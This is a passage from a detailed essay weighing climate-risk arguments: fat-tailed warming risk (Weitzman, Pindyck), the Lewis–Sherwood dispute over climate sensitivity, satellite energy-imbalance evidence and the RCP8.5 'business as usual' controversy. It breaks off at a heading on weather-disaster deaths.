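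Later evidence favours Nordhaus on this point, because the IPCC's 2021 range for climate sensitivity is much narrower than the one Weitzman used. But the usual definition of sensitivity leaves out some of the slow effects that worried Weitzman, so the narrower range only partly addresses his concern.

Nordhaus did not dismiss extreme risks. He wrote in 2010 that analysts had found no "loaded gun" but must stay alert. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he concluded that no universal rule shows when to apply cost-benefit analysis.

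### Pindyck's thin tail

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thought the argument over fat and thin tails missed the point. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) compared two probability curves for warming by the end of the century. Both gave about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C, but the fat-tailed curve gave a 4.1% chance of more than 10°C, and the thin-tailed one gave 0.7%. He assumed severe damage, with 10°C of warming destroying 91% of consumption.

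If the value of an extra unit of consumption can rise without limit, the fat tail makes its average value infinite, as in Weitzman's result. Pindyck set a limit by assuming that an extra unit stops gaining value beyond a certain temperature. The table gives the average value according to his formulas, where 1 is the value without warming. A higher figure justifies more spending on emission cuts.

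| Value stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| no limit | 13.0 | infinite |

If warming above 5°C is counted as no worse than warming of 5°C, moderate warming matters more, and the case for cutting emissions is stronger under the thin-tailed curve. That curve gives moderate warming a higher probability, with a 22% chance of more than 3°C compared with 16% for the fat-tailed curve.

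Pindyck thought that the most likely outcomes could not justify very strict emission cuts and that the case for them had to rest on the possibility of catastrophe. He was not arguing for weak climate policy. The case for strict cuts requires only a significant chance of a disaster that policy could prevent, and even a thin-tailed probability distribution may include such a chance. He knew of no data that could show whether the tail is thin or fat, and climate models can produce either depending on their inputs, so a more elaborate model would not settle the question.

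### Weitzman's reply to both

In his 2011 article, Weitzman called infinity "a side show" and agreed that a floor under consumption or a limit on its value would remove it. But the answer would then depend on where the economist set the floor or the limit.

Weitzman illustrated this with a deliberately crude calculation. At a greenhouse gas concentration equivalent to 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide, his fat-tailed curve gave about a 5% chance of 10°C or more of eventual warming. Studies in the United States valued a statistical life at some 200 years of average income. If 10°C meant human extinction, a person should pay 5% of 200 years' income, or ten years' income, to avoid the risk. Weitzman said the calculation had many serious flaws. The disaster would be centuries away, which lowers the figure, and it would kill everyone instead of one person, which raises it. He wanted readers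 to see how hard it is to defend any particular upper limit.

He also argued that not knowing which curve is right should make people more cautious. If a fat and a thin tail seem equally plausible, the sensible policy is closer to the one for the fat tail, because wrongly assuming a thin tail would do much more harm than wrongly assuming a fat one. Similarly, a homeowner who hears equally credible advice for and against fire insurance should lean towards buying it. This is a good argument for some protection, but it doesn't establish how much. Weitzman acknowledged that fat tails favour stronger cuts than the standard models recommend, but he did not quantify the difference.

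The dismal theorem shows that an exact optimum such as 2.6°C or 3.75°C depends on choices about extreme outcomes that economists often make for convenience. It does not show, and Weitzman did not claim, that the world should spend nearly everything on preventing warming. He still called cost-benefit analysis "valuable, even indispensable" and asked economists to publish results for several assumptions about extremes, so that governments could see how much the results varied.

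### How Lomborg and the lukewarmers treat the tail

Even a fat tail of warming hardly affects Lomborg's calculations, because his optimum of 3.75°C relies on Nordhaus's damage function, which stays low even at extreme temperatures. Weitzman worked out what an earlier version of that function implied for 10°C of warming two centuries from now. Output would be 19% lower than without warming. If the economy otherwise grew by 2% a year, it would be 44 times as large as today instead of 55 times, which is equivalent to yearly growth of 1.9% instead of 2%. If the worst loss in the gamble above is 19% instead of 90%, the person would give up only 2.2% of income to avoid it, almost exactly the average loss.

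*Take that, Bjørn*, an article on the environmental news site Grist, used Weitzman's work against Nordhaus and Lomborg and called any analysis that leaves out plausible worst cases useless. That is too strong, because a central estimate is a sound way to compare policies whose effects are mostly in the likely range, and Nordhaus never meant his function to describe damage at 10°C of warming. But the criticism is fair when Lomborg presents 3.75°C as the right target, because choosing a target also means choosing how much risk of something worse to accept.

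Ridley responds to the small chance of catastrophe mainly by doubting that it exists. In a lecture for the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British think tank critical of climate policy, he described man-made climate change as "real but not dangerous". He also said that nobody is an expert on the future, and asked his audience to "suppose I am right" before describing what climate policy costs the poor. BusinessGreen, a British trade news site, replied that he should also say what happens if he is wrong. Even if he is probably right, the chance that he is wrong can justify some precaution.

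If forecasts are as unreliable as Ridley says, so is his own forecast of mild warming, and uncertainty about the future is a reason to insure against it. But Ridley is right that protective measures have downsides, which people who say "better safe than sorry" often leave out. Biofuel policies, one of his examples, were meant as a precaution but destroyed forests. Weitzman similarly noted that carbon dioxide buried as a remedy might leak, and that this risk must be weighed too.

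The phrase "extremely unlikely" may also make the tail sound easier to ignore than it is. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that the IPCC uses it for any probability up to 5%. By that standard, most misfortunes people insure against, such as a car crash or an early death, are extremely unlikely in any given year. He estimates that extremely unlikely climate outcomes account for about half of the expected welfare loss from climate change, or more.

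A more persuasive reply to the tail argument is that governments can start slowly and do more if the evidence worsens. Mendelsohn took this view in 2004. This approach works well for pollution that clears quickly, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time. Weitzman cites a calculation in which the concentration peaks at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stop. A century later it is still about 650, and after a thousand years about 500. Romero-Wilcock and Wieners (2026), in *Sensible climate policy in years of (still) uncertain climate sensitivity*, simulated policies that change as knowledge improves. They found that this flexibility helped very little unless climate sensitivity turned out to be very high, and that the longer governments delayed adequate policy, the less it would probably help.

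### Does the same reasoning apply to every catastrophe?

As Lomborg objected, one can imagine any neglected problem, including AIDS, leading to disaster. If a small chance of catastrophe justifies enormous spending on the climate, it seems to justify the same spending on every other possible catastrophe, and the world cannot afford all of it.

Pindyck illustrated this objection with numbers. Suppose there are 12 possible catastrophes, and people would give up 10% of world income to avoid any one of them if it were the only threat. Avoiding all 12 would take 120% of world income, so the amount worth paying for each must fall when people consider them together. But other possible disasters also push that amount up, because they make the future poorer on average and a further loss would then hurt more. Pindyck thought the strain on income would outweigh this effect unless there were only a few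 catastrophes. Even if each payment took 10% of the income left after the previous one, the 12 would consume 72% of the total.

The objection refutes any claim that a possible catastrophe deserves almost unlimited money just because it would be catastrophic, but it does not show that climate deserves none. When several dangers compete for the same money, it makes sense to compare how likely each one is, how bad it would be and how much each dollar would reduce it. This is Lomborg's own method, applied to disasters. The 2004 Copenhagen panel ranked Cline's value-at-risk tax, which was designed for a worst case, but no comparable policy for nuclear war or a new pandemic, so its list is little help in judging how climate compares with other catastrophic risks.

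In 2009 Weitzman tried to compare climate change with other possible catastrophes. He listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, runaway computer systems, nuclear proliferation and "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. He thought climate change was the most worrying but admitted that this might be "little more than raw intuition". He argued the point for only two of the others.

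Weitzman reasoned that an artificial gene in a modified crop is unlikely to overrun wild species, because countless mutations have already occurred naturally over millions of years. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past collisions. An impact of the size expected once in 100 million years has about a two in a million chance of happening within two centuries. Weitzman's 1% chance of 20°C of warming was thousands of times higher. A mechanism or a long record limits the danger in both cases, but he saw no similar limit for the climate. Greenhouse gases were rising faster than they had in at least 800,000 years, and perhaps far longer.

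This is a reasonable way to distinguish between imagined disasters. It also answers Lomborg's example of AIDS, because decades of data show roughly how AIDS spreads and kills. Weitzman has a harder time ranking pandemics in general below climate change. They have killed people all over the world before, a new one could spread within months, and he did not explain why they should worry people less. His climate probabilities have also held up poorly since 2009, so his ranking is now less secure. The objection is a good argument against giving climate change automatic priority over other catastrophes, but it does not justify leaving catastrophe out of the calculation.

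### How new evidence changes the case for action

If much of the case for climate policy depends on unlikely outcomes, better science can weaken that case by showing that they are less likely than previously thought. Freeman, Groom and colleagues examined this possibility in *Beliefs, evidence, and climate action* (*Energy Economics*, August 2026), using the IPCC's 2013 and 2021 reports. Between the two reports, the likely range for climate sensitivity narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The full calculations are in their 2025 working version of the article, *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness*.

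In their model, the amount worth paying to prevent all future climate damage rises with

(average climate sensitivity)² + variance

A policymaker who adopts the IPCC's view should be willing to pay less after 2021, because the average of the possible values rose only slightly while their variance, or spread, shrank a great deal.

However, few policymakers approach a report with no opinion. Freeman and colleagues imagined one who expects a sensitivity of 2°C but is very unsure, and who revises that view using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for combining earlier beliefs with new evidence. The last column of the table follows from the figures they give for each curve.

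| Belief about climate sensitivity | Average | Chance above 6°C | Average² + variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC 2013 | 3.2°C | 8.4% | 14.2 |
| IPCC 2021 | 3.3°C | 0.4% | 11.5 |
| Doubtful policymaker, before reading | 2.0°C | 4.1% | 8.0 |
| The same, after the 2013 report only | 2.5°C | 1.7% | 7.6 |
| The same, after the 2021 report only | 3.1°C | 0.1% | 10.1 |

After the 2013 report, this policymaker expects more warming but worries less about extremes, and is willing to pay slightly less. The 2021 report raises expected warming enough to outweigh the lower chance of extreme warming, so the policymaker, who began with doubts, is willing to pay more. The same report reduces willingness to pay for someone who accepts the IPCC's figures outright.

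The IPCC's estimate increases this policymaker's willingness to pay only if its median exceeds about 2.8°C. The median was 2.7°C in 2013 and 3.2°C in 2021. The result may also help to explain an experiment that Freeman and colleagues cite, in which people who learned of the scientific consensus became more likely to believe that humans were changing the climate, but no more willing to donate money to fight climate change. Such people may be prejudiced or inattentive, but they could also be reasoning correctly.

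The imagined policymaker is an unusual lukewarmer, who gives a one in three chance to a sensitivity below 1°C but also takes very high values seriously. Many lukewarmers are more certain. For someone who expects 2°C with a standard deviation of only 0.5°C, the same rule puts the turning point at about 2.1°C, and either report should make that person more willing to pay. McDermott (2021), in *Skeptic priors and climate consensus*, reached a compatible result using temperature records. The evidence outweighed all but the most extreme doubts, and most of his imagined sceptics ended up close to the estimates in the scientific literature.

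Freeman and colleagues' formula assumes that harm rises roughly with the square of warming, so a 1% chance of ruin counts for much less than it does in Weitzman's model, and the formula does not test the dismal theorem. Their curve for the 2021 report implies only about a one in a million chance that sensitivity exceeds 10°C, but they chose it to match the IPCC's likely range, and its far end is a guess of the kind Weitzman warned about. Still, the case for strong climate policy now depends less on extreme sensitivity than it did in 2009, and more on whether the middle estimate of about 3°C is right.

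## Is the climate less sensitive than most scientists estimate?

The climate is probably not less sensitive than most scientists estimate, although the true value could well be somewhat below the usual figure of about 3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Lukewarmers and the US Energy Department's 2025 review have relied on lower figures, many of which come from one researcher, Nic Lewis, and one method. The difference matters for the rest of the critics' case because, if damage rises with the square of warming, as in DICE, Lewis's latest estimate of 2.16°C implies roughly half the long-run damage that 3.1°C does for the same amount of carbon dioxide.

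### The energy-budget method

Extra greenhouse gas traps heat, and the planet warms until it again loses as much energy as it receives. Climate scientists call the initial push the "forcing" and measure it in watts per square metre (W/m²). Because the oceans warm slowly, the warming so far has balanced only part of the forcing, and the rest is still heating the sea. The energy-budget method takes the warming per unit of balanced forcing and scales it up to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

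sensitivity = forcing from doubled CO₂ × observed warming ÷ (total forcing − heat entering the oceans)

Lewis and Judith Curry applied this formula to the change between 1869–1882 and 2007–2016, as Lewis (2018) explained in *The impact of recent forcing and ocean heat uptake data on estimates*. Lewis (2019) gives the increase in total forcing as 2.52 W/m². Lewis and Curry's published results imply that the other inputs were about 3.80 W/m² of forcing for doubled carbon dioxide, 0.88°C of warming and 0.50 W/m² of extra heat uptake.

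3.80 × 0.88 ÷ (2.52 − 0.50) = 1.66°C

Lewis and Curry's 90% range for climate sensitivity was 1.15 to 2.7°C. Leaving heat uptake out of the calculation gives the transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after growing by 1% a year for about 70 years. They put it at 1.33°C. The climate models in the IPCC's 2013 report had median values of 3.2°C for sensitivity and 1.8°C for the transient response.

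The method is attractive because it depends much less on complex climate models than other approaches do. The choice of dates also makes little difference. Lewis and Curry tried four pairs of periods and got estimates between 1.65 and 1.69°C. When Kevin Cowtan and Peter Jacobs objected that comparing two short periods was less reliable than using the whole temperature record, Lewis and Curry used the whole record and again found a transient response of about 1.3°C.

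The weak point is the total forcing. Scientists know the contribution of greenhouse gases fairly well, but burning fuel also produces aerosols, tiny particles that reflect sunlight and alter clouds. Aerosols have offset some of the warming, and nobody knows exactly how much. Lewis (2018) told a reader of Curry's blog that his central estimate of their cooling effect in 2016 was about 0.8 W/m². Only that number is changed in the table.

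| Aerosol cooling | Total forcing | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 W/m² | 2.92 W/m² | 1.4°C |
| 0.8 W/m² (Lewis and Curry) | 2.52 W/m² | 1.7°C |
| 1.2 W/m² | 2.12 W/m² | 2.1°C |
| 1.6 W/m² | 1.72 W/m² | 2.7°C |
| 2.0 W/m² | 1.32 W/m² | 4.1°C |

Each step adds the same amount of cooling, but sensitivity rises by more each time because the bottom of the fraction shrinks towards zero. The method is therefore much better at ruling out very low values than very high ones. Andrews and Forster (2019) list the IPCC's 2013 range for total forcing since the 1860s and 1870s as 1.0 to 3.2 W/m². With Lewis and Curry's other inputs, the low end of that range gives a sensitivity of 6.7°C and the high end gives 1.2°C.

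Lewis has been open about this. In *Updated climate sensitivity estimates* (Lewis, 2016), he replaced the IPCC's aerosol figures with Bjorn Stevens's more precise estimate of a weaker aerosol effect. The best estimate of sensitivity fell by just over 10%, but the upper end of the 90% range dropped from 4.45 to 2.38°C. Much of the apparent confidence that sensitivity is low can thus come from one judgement about aerosols.

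### Why the pattern of past warming matters

The formula also assumes that each degree of future warming will make the planet shed as much extra heat as each degree has since the nineteenth century. That depends partly on where the warming occurs. For several decades the eastern tropical Pacific warmed little or even cooled while the western side warmed. Low clouds, which reflect sunlight, form readily over cool water, so this pattern held global warming back. Most climate models project that the east will eventually warm faster than the west. If it does, the clouds will thin and the same forcing will produce more warming than the historical record suggests.

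Estimates of this "pattern effect" vary a good deal. Armour (2017) used climate models to correct the energy-budget results and raised the best estimate to 2.9°C, with a 90% range of 1.7 to 7.1°C. Lewis and Curry calculated a much smaller correction for feedbacks that change over time, from 1.66 to 1.76°C. In *Climate sensitivity of GFDL's CM4.0*, Winton, Adcroft and colleagues (2020) tested the energy-budget method on an American climate model whose sensitivity was already known, and it gave a figure significantly below the model's actual sensitivity. They also found that the model had warmed too much in recent decades, probably because its transient response was too high, so the test doesn't show that the model is right about the climate.

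In 2018 Timothy Andrews of the UK Met Office and his colleagues fed the observed history of sea temperatures and sea ice into six models. The models behaved as if their sensitivity were 40% lower, on average, than their long-term value. Lewis (2018) replied that the result depended on the data. When Andrews's team reran two of the models with a newer dataset, the effect disappeared, mainly because the two datasets differ on Antarctic sea ice in the 1970s. The team had reported this result only in the supplementary material, and Lewis was right to draw attention to it.

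Since then, estimates have moved closer together on how much less heat the planet will shed, per degree of warming, once the pattern changes. Lewis now uses 0.35 W/m² per degree, and most of his opponents use about 0.5. In Lewis and Curry's calculation, the planet shed 2.3 W/m² per degree. Subtracting 0.35 raises their lukewarm estimate of 1.66°C to about 1.95°C, and subtracting 0.5 raises it to 2.1°C. If aerosol cooling is also 1.2 W/m² instead of 0.8, the result is 2.8°C, which is a conventional estimate. Both changes are well within the range of current scientific opinion.

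Lewis's best reply is that the models may be wrong about the Pacific. They have failed to reproduce the pattern of warming observed so far, and several recent studies suggest that greenhouse gases warm the western Pacific more than the east. If so, corrections based on the models are too large. Even if the east eventually catches up, a long delay would mean less warming this century.

### Sherwood's assessment and Lewis's recalculation

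Because the historical record leaves so much room for argument, the climate scientist Steven Sherwood and 24 co-authors combined it with other evidence in 2020. They used three lines of evidence:

- the physics of individual feedbacks, such as the response of clouds to warming
- the warming since the nineteenth century
- ancient climates, chiefly the last ice age and a warm period about three million years ago

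"An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence" (Sherwood et al., 2020) gives a median sensitivity of 3.1°C, with a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. The IPCC adopted a similar but slightly wider range the following year.

In 2022, Lewis reworked the assessment by Sherwood's team, using the same three kinds of evidence. His median estimate of climate sensitivity was 2.16°C, with a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7°C and a 90% range of 1.55 to 3.2°C. Sherwood's team had estimated a 5% chance that sensitivity was below 2.3°C, while Lewis put that chance above 50%.

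In a 2024 opinion article, Sherwood and Chris Forest said that Lewis had used evidence selectively. They blamed his low estimate mainly on two choices, a small pattern effect and weak aerosol cooling. Lewis answered in *Comment on "Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"* (Lewis, 2025), which shows how the median moved as he made each group of changes in turn.

| Change, added to those above it | Median sensitivity |
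|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues, as published | 3.1°C |
| Corrected statistics and a different starting assumption | 3.23°C |
| Lower forcing from doubled CO₂, and a related conversion factor | 2.82°C |
| IPCC's 2021 figures for past temperatures and for forcings other than aerosols | 2.64°C |
| Less ice-age cooling, and more forcing behind it | 2.51°C |
| New model results for the ancient warm period | 2.36°C |
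| Weaker cloud feedback, and a small change to basic heat loss | 2.19°C |
| Weaker aerosol cooling and a smaller pattern effect | 2.16°C |

The two choices that Sherwood and Forest had blamed lowered the median by only 0.03°C. In the online discussion of Lewis's draft, *Comment on "Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"* (Lewis, 2025), Sherwood conceded that they might have been mistaken about this. He also said that Lewis's statistical approach had narrowed the range, but the approach had widened it slightly.

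Sherwood's broader criticism is harder to dismiss. He accused Lewis of a "one-sided re-interpretation of evidence", adopting the IPCC's newer figures where they lowered the sensitivity estimate and passing over those that would have raised it. Lewis replied that his statistical corrections had raised the estimate, and that each new input should be judged by whether it is better than the old one. That is the right standard, and several of his changes meet it. But all six of his groups of input changes lowered the median, and an analyst with no leaning either way would expect at least some of them to raise it.

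The largest reduction, from 3.23 to 2.82°C, comes mostly from a disputed technical correction. To measure a climate model's sensitivity, researchers usually quadruple its carbon dioxide, plot the energy imbalance against the warming for 150 years, and draw a straight line through the points. The real relationship is curved, so the line starts below the true forcing. Lewis argues that anyone who estimates feedback from the line's slope must also take the forcing from its starting point, and that Sherwood's team overestimated sensitivity by about 16% in two lines of evidence by not doing so. Sherwood answered that the team had not taken its feedbacks from such slopes, so Lewis's adjustment created the inconsistency it was meant to remove. He added that the team's forcing and feedback values were close to those of the climate models and gave about the same sensitivity, 3.1°C.

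The exchange did not settle this question. If Sherwood is right about it and Lewis is right about everything else, the median would be roughly 2.5°C, assuming that the later changes lower the median by the same proportion.

The ice-age evidence is also less firm than it appears. In his 2016 article, Lewis combined 4°C of ice-age cooling with a forcing of 6 to 11 W/m² and got a sensitivity of 1.75°C. By the same arithmetic, each further degree of cooling raises the estimated sensitivity by more than 0.4°C. Two later studies found stronger cooling. Lewis prefers a third, by James Annan and colleagues, because he thinks Annan's team did more to stop climate models from influencing the result.

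In a plainer account of the dispute, *Addressing misconceptions about Climate Sensitivity research*, Lewis stresses that he could give up his three most disputed inputs, on clouds, aerosols and the pattern effect, and still keep over 80% of the reduction, with a median of about 2.35°C. This is a fair defence against the 2024 article, but his result still depends on the forcing adjustment and on his reading of ancient climates.

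### The satellite record of Earth's energy imbalance

Satellites offer a newer test. Since 2001 they have measured the difference between the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. This imbalance, which is the heat uptake in Lewis and Curry's formula, has grown quickly. If nothing else changed, an extra 0.5 W/m² of heat uptake would raise their estimate from 1.66 to 2.2°C. But temperature and forcing have also risen, so this calculation isn't a proper update.

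Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, compared the satellite record for 2001–2023 with a large set of climate models. The overall growth of the imbalance was a poor guide to sensitivity. But when they separated sunlight from infrared heat, the models with a sensitivity below 2.5°C matched the record poorly. The sunlight the planet absorbs and the infrared it gives off both rose strongly over the period, while the low-sensitivity models show only weak trends in both.

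The link arises because more sensitive models tend to lose more reflective cloud, snow and ice as they warm, so they absorb more sunlight, and their hotter surfaces then give off more infrared. Myhre and colleagues also considered other explanations for the mismatch. The unusual pattern of Pacific sea temperatures is unlikely to be the main cause, because giving one low-sensitivity model the observed sea temperatures did not close the gap. Cleaner air has also let in more sunlight, but the models would have to underestimate the decline in aerosol cooling by at least half for a sensitivity of 2.5°C to fit.

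This is good evidence against the existing low-sensitivity models, but weaker evidence against low sensitivity itself. Someone might build a low-sensitivity model that treats clouds differently and does match the satellite data. None of the models, whatever their sensitivity, absorbed as much extra sunlight per degree of warming as the real planet did, so all of them may be missing something.

Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, extended the comparison to 2025 using 239 runs of 30 models. Most models underestimated the growth of Earth's energy imbalance, and only 10 were consistent with it, while 13 matched its average size. The models overestimated the imbalance at the start of the period and underestimated it at the end.

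Bimpiri and colleagues think this points to natural variability or to errors in the forcing that modellers supplied, rather than to a higher sensitivity than the models have. La Niña conditions, which cool the eastern Pacific, were common early in the record and reduced the imbalance, but the eastern Pacific warmed more later. Aerosol pollution has also fallen faster than the models assumed. The team suspected that modellers had assumed too many volcanic particles for the years after 2014, but found signs of this in only a few models.

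If natural variability explains much of the trend, the trend is a less reliable guide to sensitivity than Myhre and colleagues suggest. However, the average size of the imbalance also supports their conclusion. Models with a sensitivity of 3 to 5°C matched it best, because a more sensitive planet has to warm further before it regains its balance. This result depends on the models having roughly the right forcing, so uncertainty about aerosols affects it too.

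### How have the low forecasts done?

Lukewarmers have published many more estimates of sensitivity than forecasts of temperature. In the clearest forecast, from 2018, Lewis said that warming over the coming decades would be only 70% of the average in the climate models of the time, and 55% in later centuries.

Recent warming provides a rough test of these estimates. By Lewis's 2016 figures, greenhouse gas forcing was growing by nearly 0.4 W/m² a decade, and Myhre and colleagues put the decline in aerosol cooling at about 0.16, for a total of about 0.54 W/m² a decade. That would warm the planet by 0.19°C a decade with Lewis and Curry's transient response of 1.33°C, or by 0.25°C with the models' 1.8°C. The observed rate from 2001 to 2025 was between the two, at somewhat more than 0.2°C a decade, and 2023, 2024 and 2025 were the three warmest years on record.

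So far, warming has been faster than Lewis's figure implies, but not by enough to refute it. Natural variability can hide a difference of this size for a long time. Bimpiri and colleagues compared average temperatures in 2001–2012 and 2013–2024. Among the model runs whose initial imbalance matched satellite measurements, one cooled between the two periods and another warmed more than twice as much as the real world. Lukewarmers are right that some models warm too much, and every run of one Canadian model warmed more than the planet did. But the slow warming of the early 2000s, which drew newspapers to the lukewarm view around 2013, did not last.

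### How likely is a low value?

Steven Mosher's bet that climate sensitivity is below 3°C has close to even odds, since 3°C is the IPCC's best estimate. Matt Ridley's preferred figure of 2°C is much less likely, because it is at the bottom of the IPCC's 90% range of 2 to 5°C, which leaves about a one in twenty chance of anything lower.

Lewis's own later work weakens the case for the 1.66°C estimate he published with Curry. His 2022 analysis implies only about a one in six chance that sensitivity is below 1.75°C. His estimate from the historical record alone, without any correction for the pattern effect, was 2.1°C.

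Sherwood puts the probability of a climate sensitivity below 2.3°C at 5%, while Lewis puts it at 50% or more. Lewis found real errors, and an independent recalculation of an influential result deserves some weight. But his analysis depends on a disputed adjustment and a series of choices that all lower the estimated sensitivity, and satellite evidence has since counted against his conclusion. Giving his analysis a one in six chance of being the better one yields a probability of about 12%. Allowing for the satellite evidence, 10% seems reasonable.

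A low sensitivity is likely enough that governments should take it into account, but they can't rely on it, especially as the IPCC's figures allow up to a one-in-six chance that sensitivity is above 4°C. Even a low value would not make emission cuts pointless. Richard Millar, an Oxford climate scientist, argued on RealClimate in 2014 that the uncertainty about the transient response makes little difference to practical policy. For a target such as 2°C, he suggested, a value at the low end might only make an otherwise impossible rate of emission cuts achievable.

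## Were the warnings of catastrophe exaggerated?

Some warnings were exaggerated. Researchers and journalists often presented an extreme emissions scenario as the world's likely future, and some campaigners predicted death on a scale that no scientific assessment supports. The critics are also right that weather disasters kill far fewer people than they used to, and that disaster losses have grown mostly because there is more property to destroy. But neither trend measures how dangerous the weather has become, and the number of people who die from cold today is a poor guide to what further warming will do.

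### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Climate modellers have to assume some path for future emissions. In 2011 researchers published four paths for them to share, each numbered by the extra energy the planet would be trapping in 2100, in watts per square metre. The highest, RCP8.5, describes a world without climate policy in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises about fivefold. In 2013 the IPCC projected that this path would lead to 4.3°C of warming by 2081–2100, according to *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026).

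The researchers who created RCP8.5 placed it at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* that those scenarios were not designed to be equally likely, so the ranking does not mean RCP8.5 had a one in ten chance of occurring. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the 2011 project that produced it, says it was never a likely outcome, but many researchers called it "business as usual". Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

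Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi, of the University of British Columbia, attacked the assumption about coal. In *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* (2016), they traced it to old estimates that coal reserves would last 300 years or more, which had led modellers to treat coal as an almost unlimited substitute for oil and gas. In 2017 they called the fivefold increase "exceptionally unlikely". Pielke, in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, adds that the scenario needed five times the world's proven coal reserves, large amounts of liquid fuel made from coal, and a slowdown in the long fall of solar costs. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) raises the possibility that supplying the coal would mean mining Antarctica, which a treaty forbids.

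*Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) put the chance of exceeding the total emissions in RCP8.5's successor below 1%. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* asking their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. Pielke and Ritchie, in *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment* (2020), accused the field of misusing scenarios for more than a decade. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021), published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, they called this misuse one of the most significant failures of scientific integrity so far this century.

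These critics disagree about whether the RCP8.5 scenario was ever plausible. Pielke says it never was, and that climate policy therefore deserves no credit for avoiding it. Hausfather and colleagues think that cheap clean energy and policy made it implausible. In the decade before 2011, global emissions had grown by 30% and coal use by nearly 50%, so rapid growth did not look absurd at the time. In an interview for E&E News' *Worst climate scenario probably won't happen, scientists say*, Ritchie described RCP8.5 as a continuation of China's coal boom for more than 90 years, and gave the Paris Agreement some of the credit for making it less likely.

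Hausfather and colleagues also tried to measure the real progress. Published no-policy scenarios led on average to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and current policies to about 2.8°C, an improvement of 0.7°C. Measuring from RCP8.5 instead would give an improvement of 1.7°C, more than doubling the apparent success of climate policy. Hausfather and colleagues thus concede a good part of Pielke's argument.

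Scientists have sound reasons to run an extreme scenario. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios*, explains that to study a world 3 or 4°C warmer, they needed model runs that got that hot, and in practice only the highest scenario supplied enough of them. Strong warming is also easier to distinguish from natural variability. And when a model responds too weakly, an exaggerated scenario may give a more realistic result. In one comparison, no model of the Greenland ice sheet showed melting as fast as the real rate, even under RCP8.5.

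The climate could also reach RCP8.5's level of heating with lower emissions, if warming makes land and oceans absorb less carbon dioxide or release more methane. Sarofim and colleagues estimate about a 3 in 10,000 chance that emissions in 2100 will be as high as those in RCP8.5's successor, but about a 1 in 200 chance of that much heating. Pielke accepts that extreme scenarios are useful for exploration, so the remaining dispute is mainly about how scientists described RCP8.5.

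Chris Field and Marcia McNutt defended the phrase "business as usual" in *Climate Scenarios and Reality* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), writing that it was still an accurate name for a future of fossil fuels and no climate policy. This is hard to defend, because other no-policy scenarios had far lower emissions, some as low as those of RCP4.5, one of the two middle paths. NASA scientists replying in the same issue agreed that the phrase was poorly defined and said that recent IPCC reports did not use it. Schmidt had written on RealClimate in 2020 that dropping the phrase was fine but not very substantive.

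The critics are right to fault the research papers that treated RCP8.5 as the expected future, and the headlines that followed. The IPCC was less at fault. *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024) quotes the IPCC's 2021 report as calling the likelihood of such high emissions "low", but that warning was brief and the report still relied heavily on high scenarios. Schmidt says that banks and consultants also used the later scenarios as if they were predictions.

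None of the scenarios for the next IPCC report has emissions that high. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, write that such emissions "have become implausible" because of renewable energy costs, climate policy and recent trends, though they also call plausibility a subjective judgement. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. Emissions below zero mean that people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit.

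| Scenario | CO₂ in 2100, billion tonnes a year | Total CO₂ 2024–2100, billion tonnes | Warming in 2100 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor to RCP8.5 | 126 | about 7,600 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
| New high: governments undo climate policy | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| New medium: current policies continue | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| New low | −9 | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| New very low | −6 | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

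The most hopeful scenarios have also been dropped, since warming passes 1.5°C in all the new ones. Donald Trump falsely announced in May 2026 that a UN committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC does not write the scenarios, and a scenario is not a forecast. But Pielke, Ritchie and Matthew Burgess can fairly claim some vindication. According to AEI's *Climate science is about to make a huge mistake*, they found in 2022 that plausible scenarios led to 2 to 3°C of warming by 2100.

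### Deaths from weather disasters

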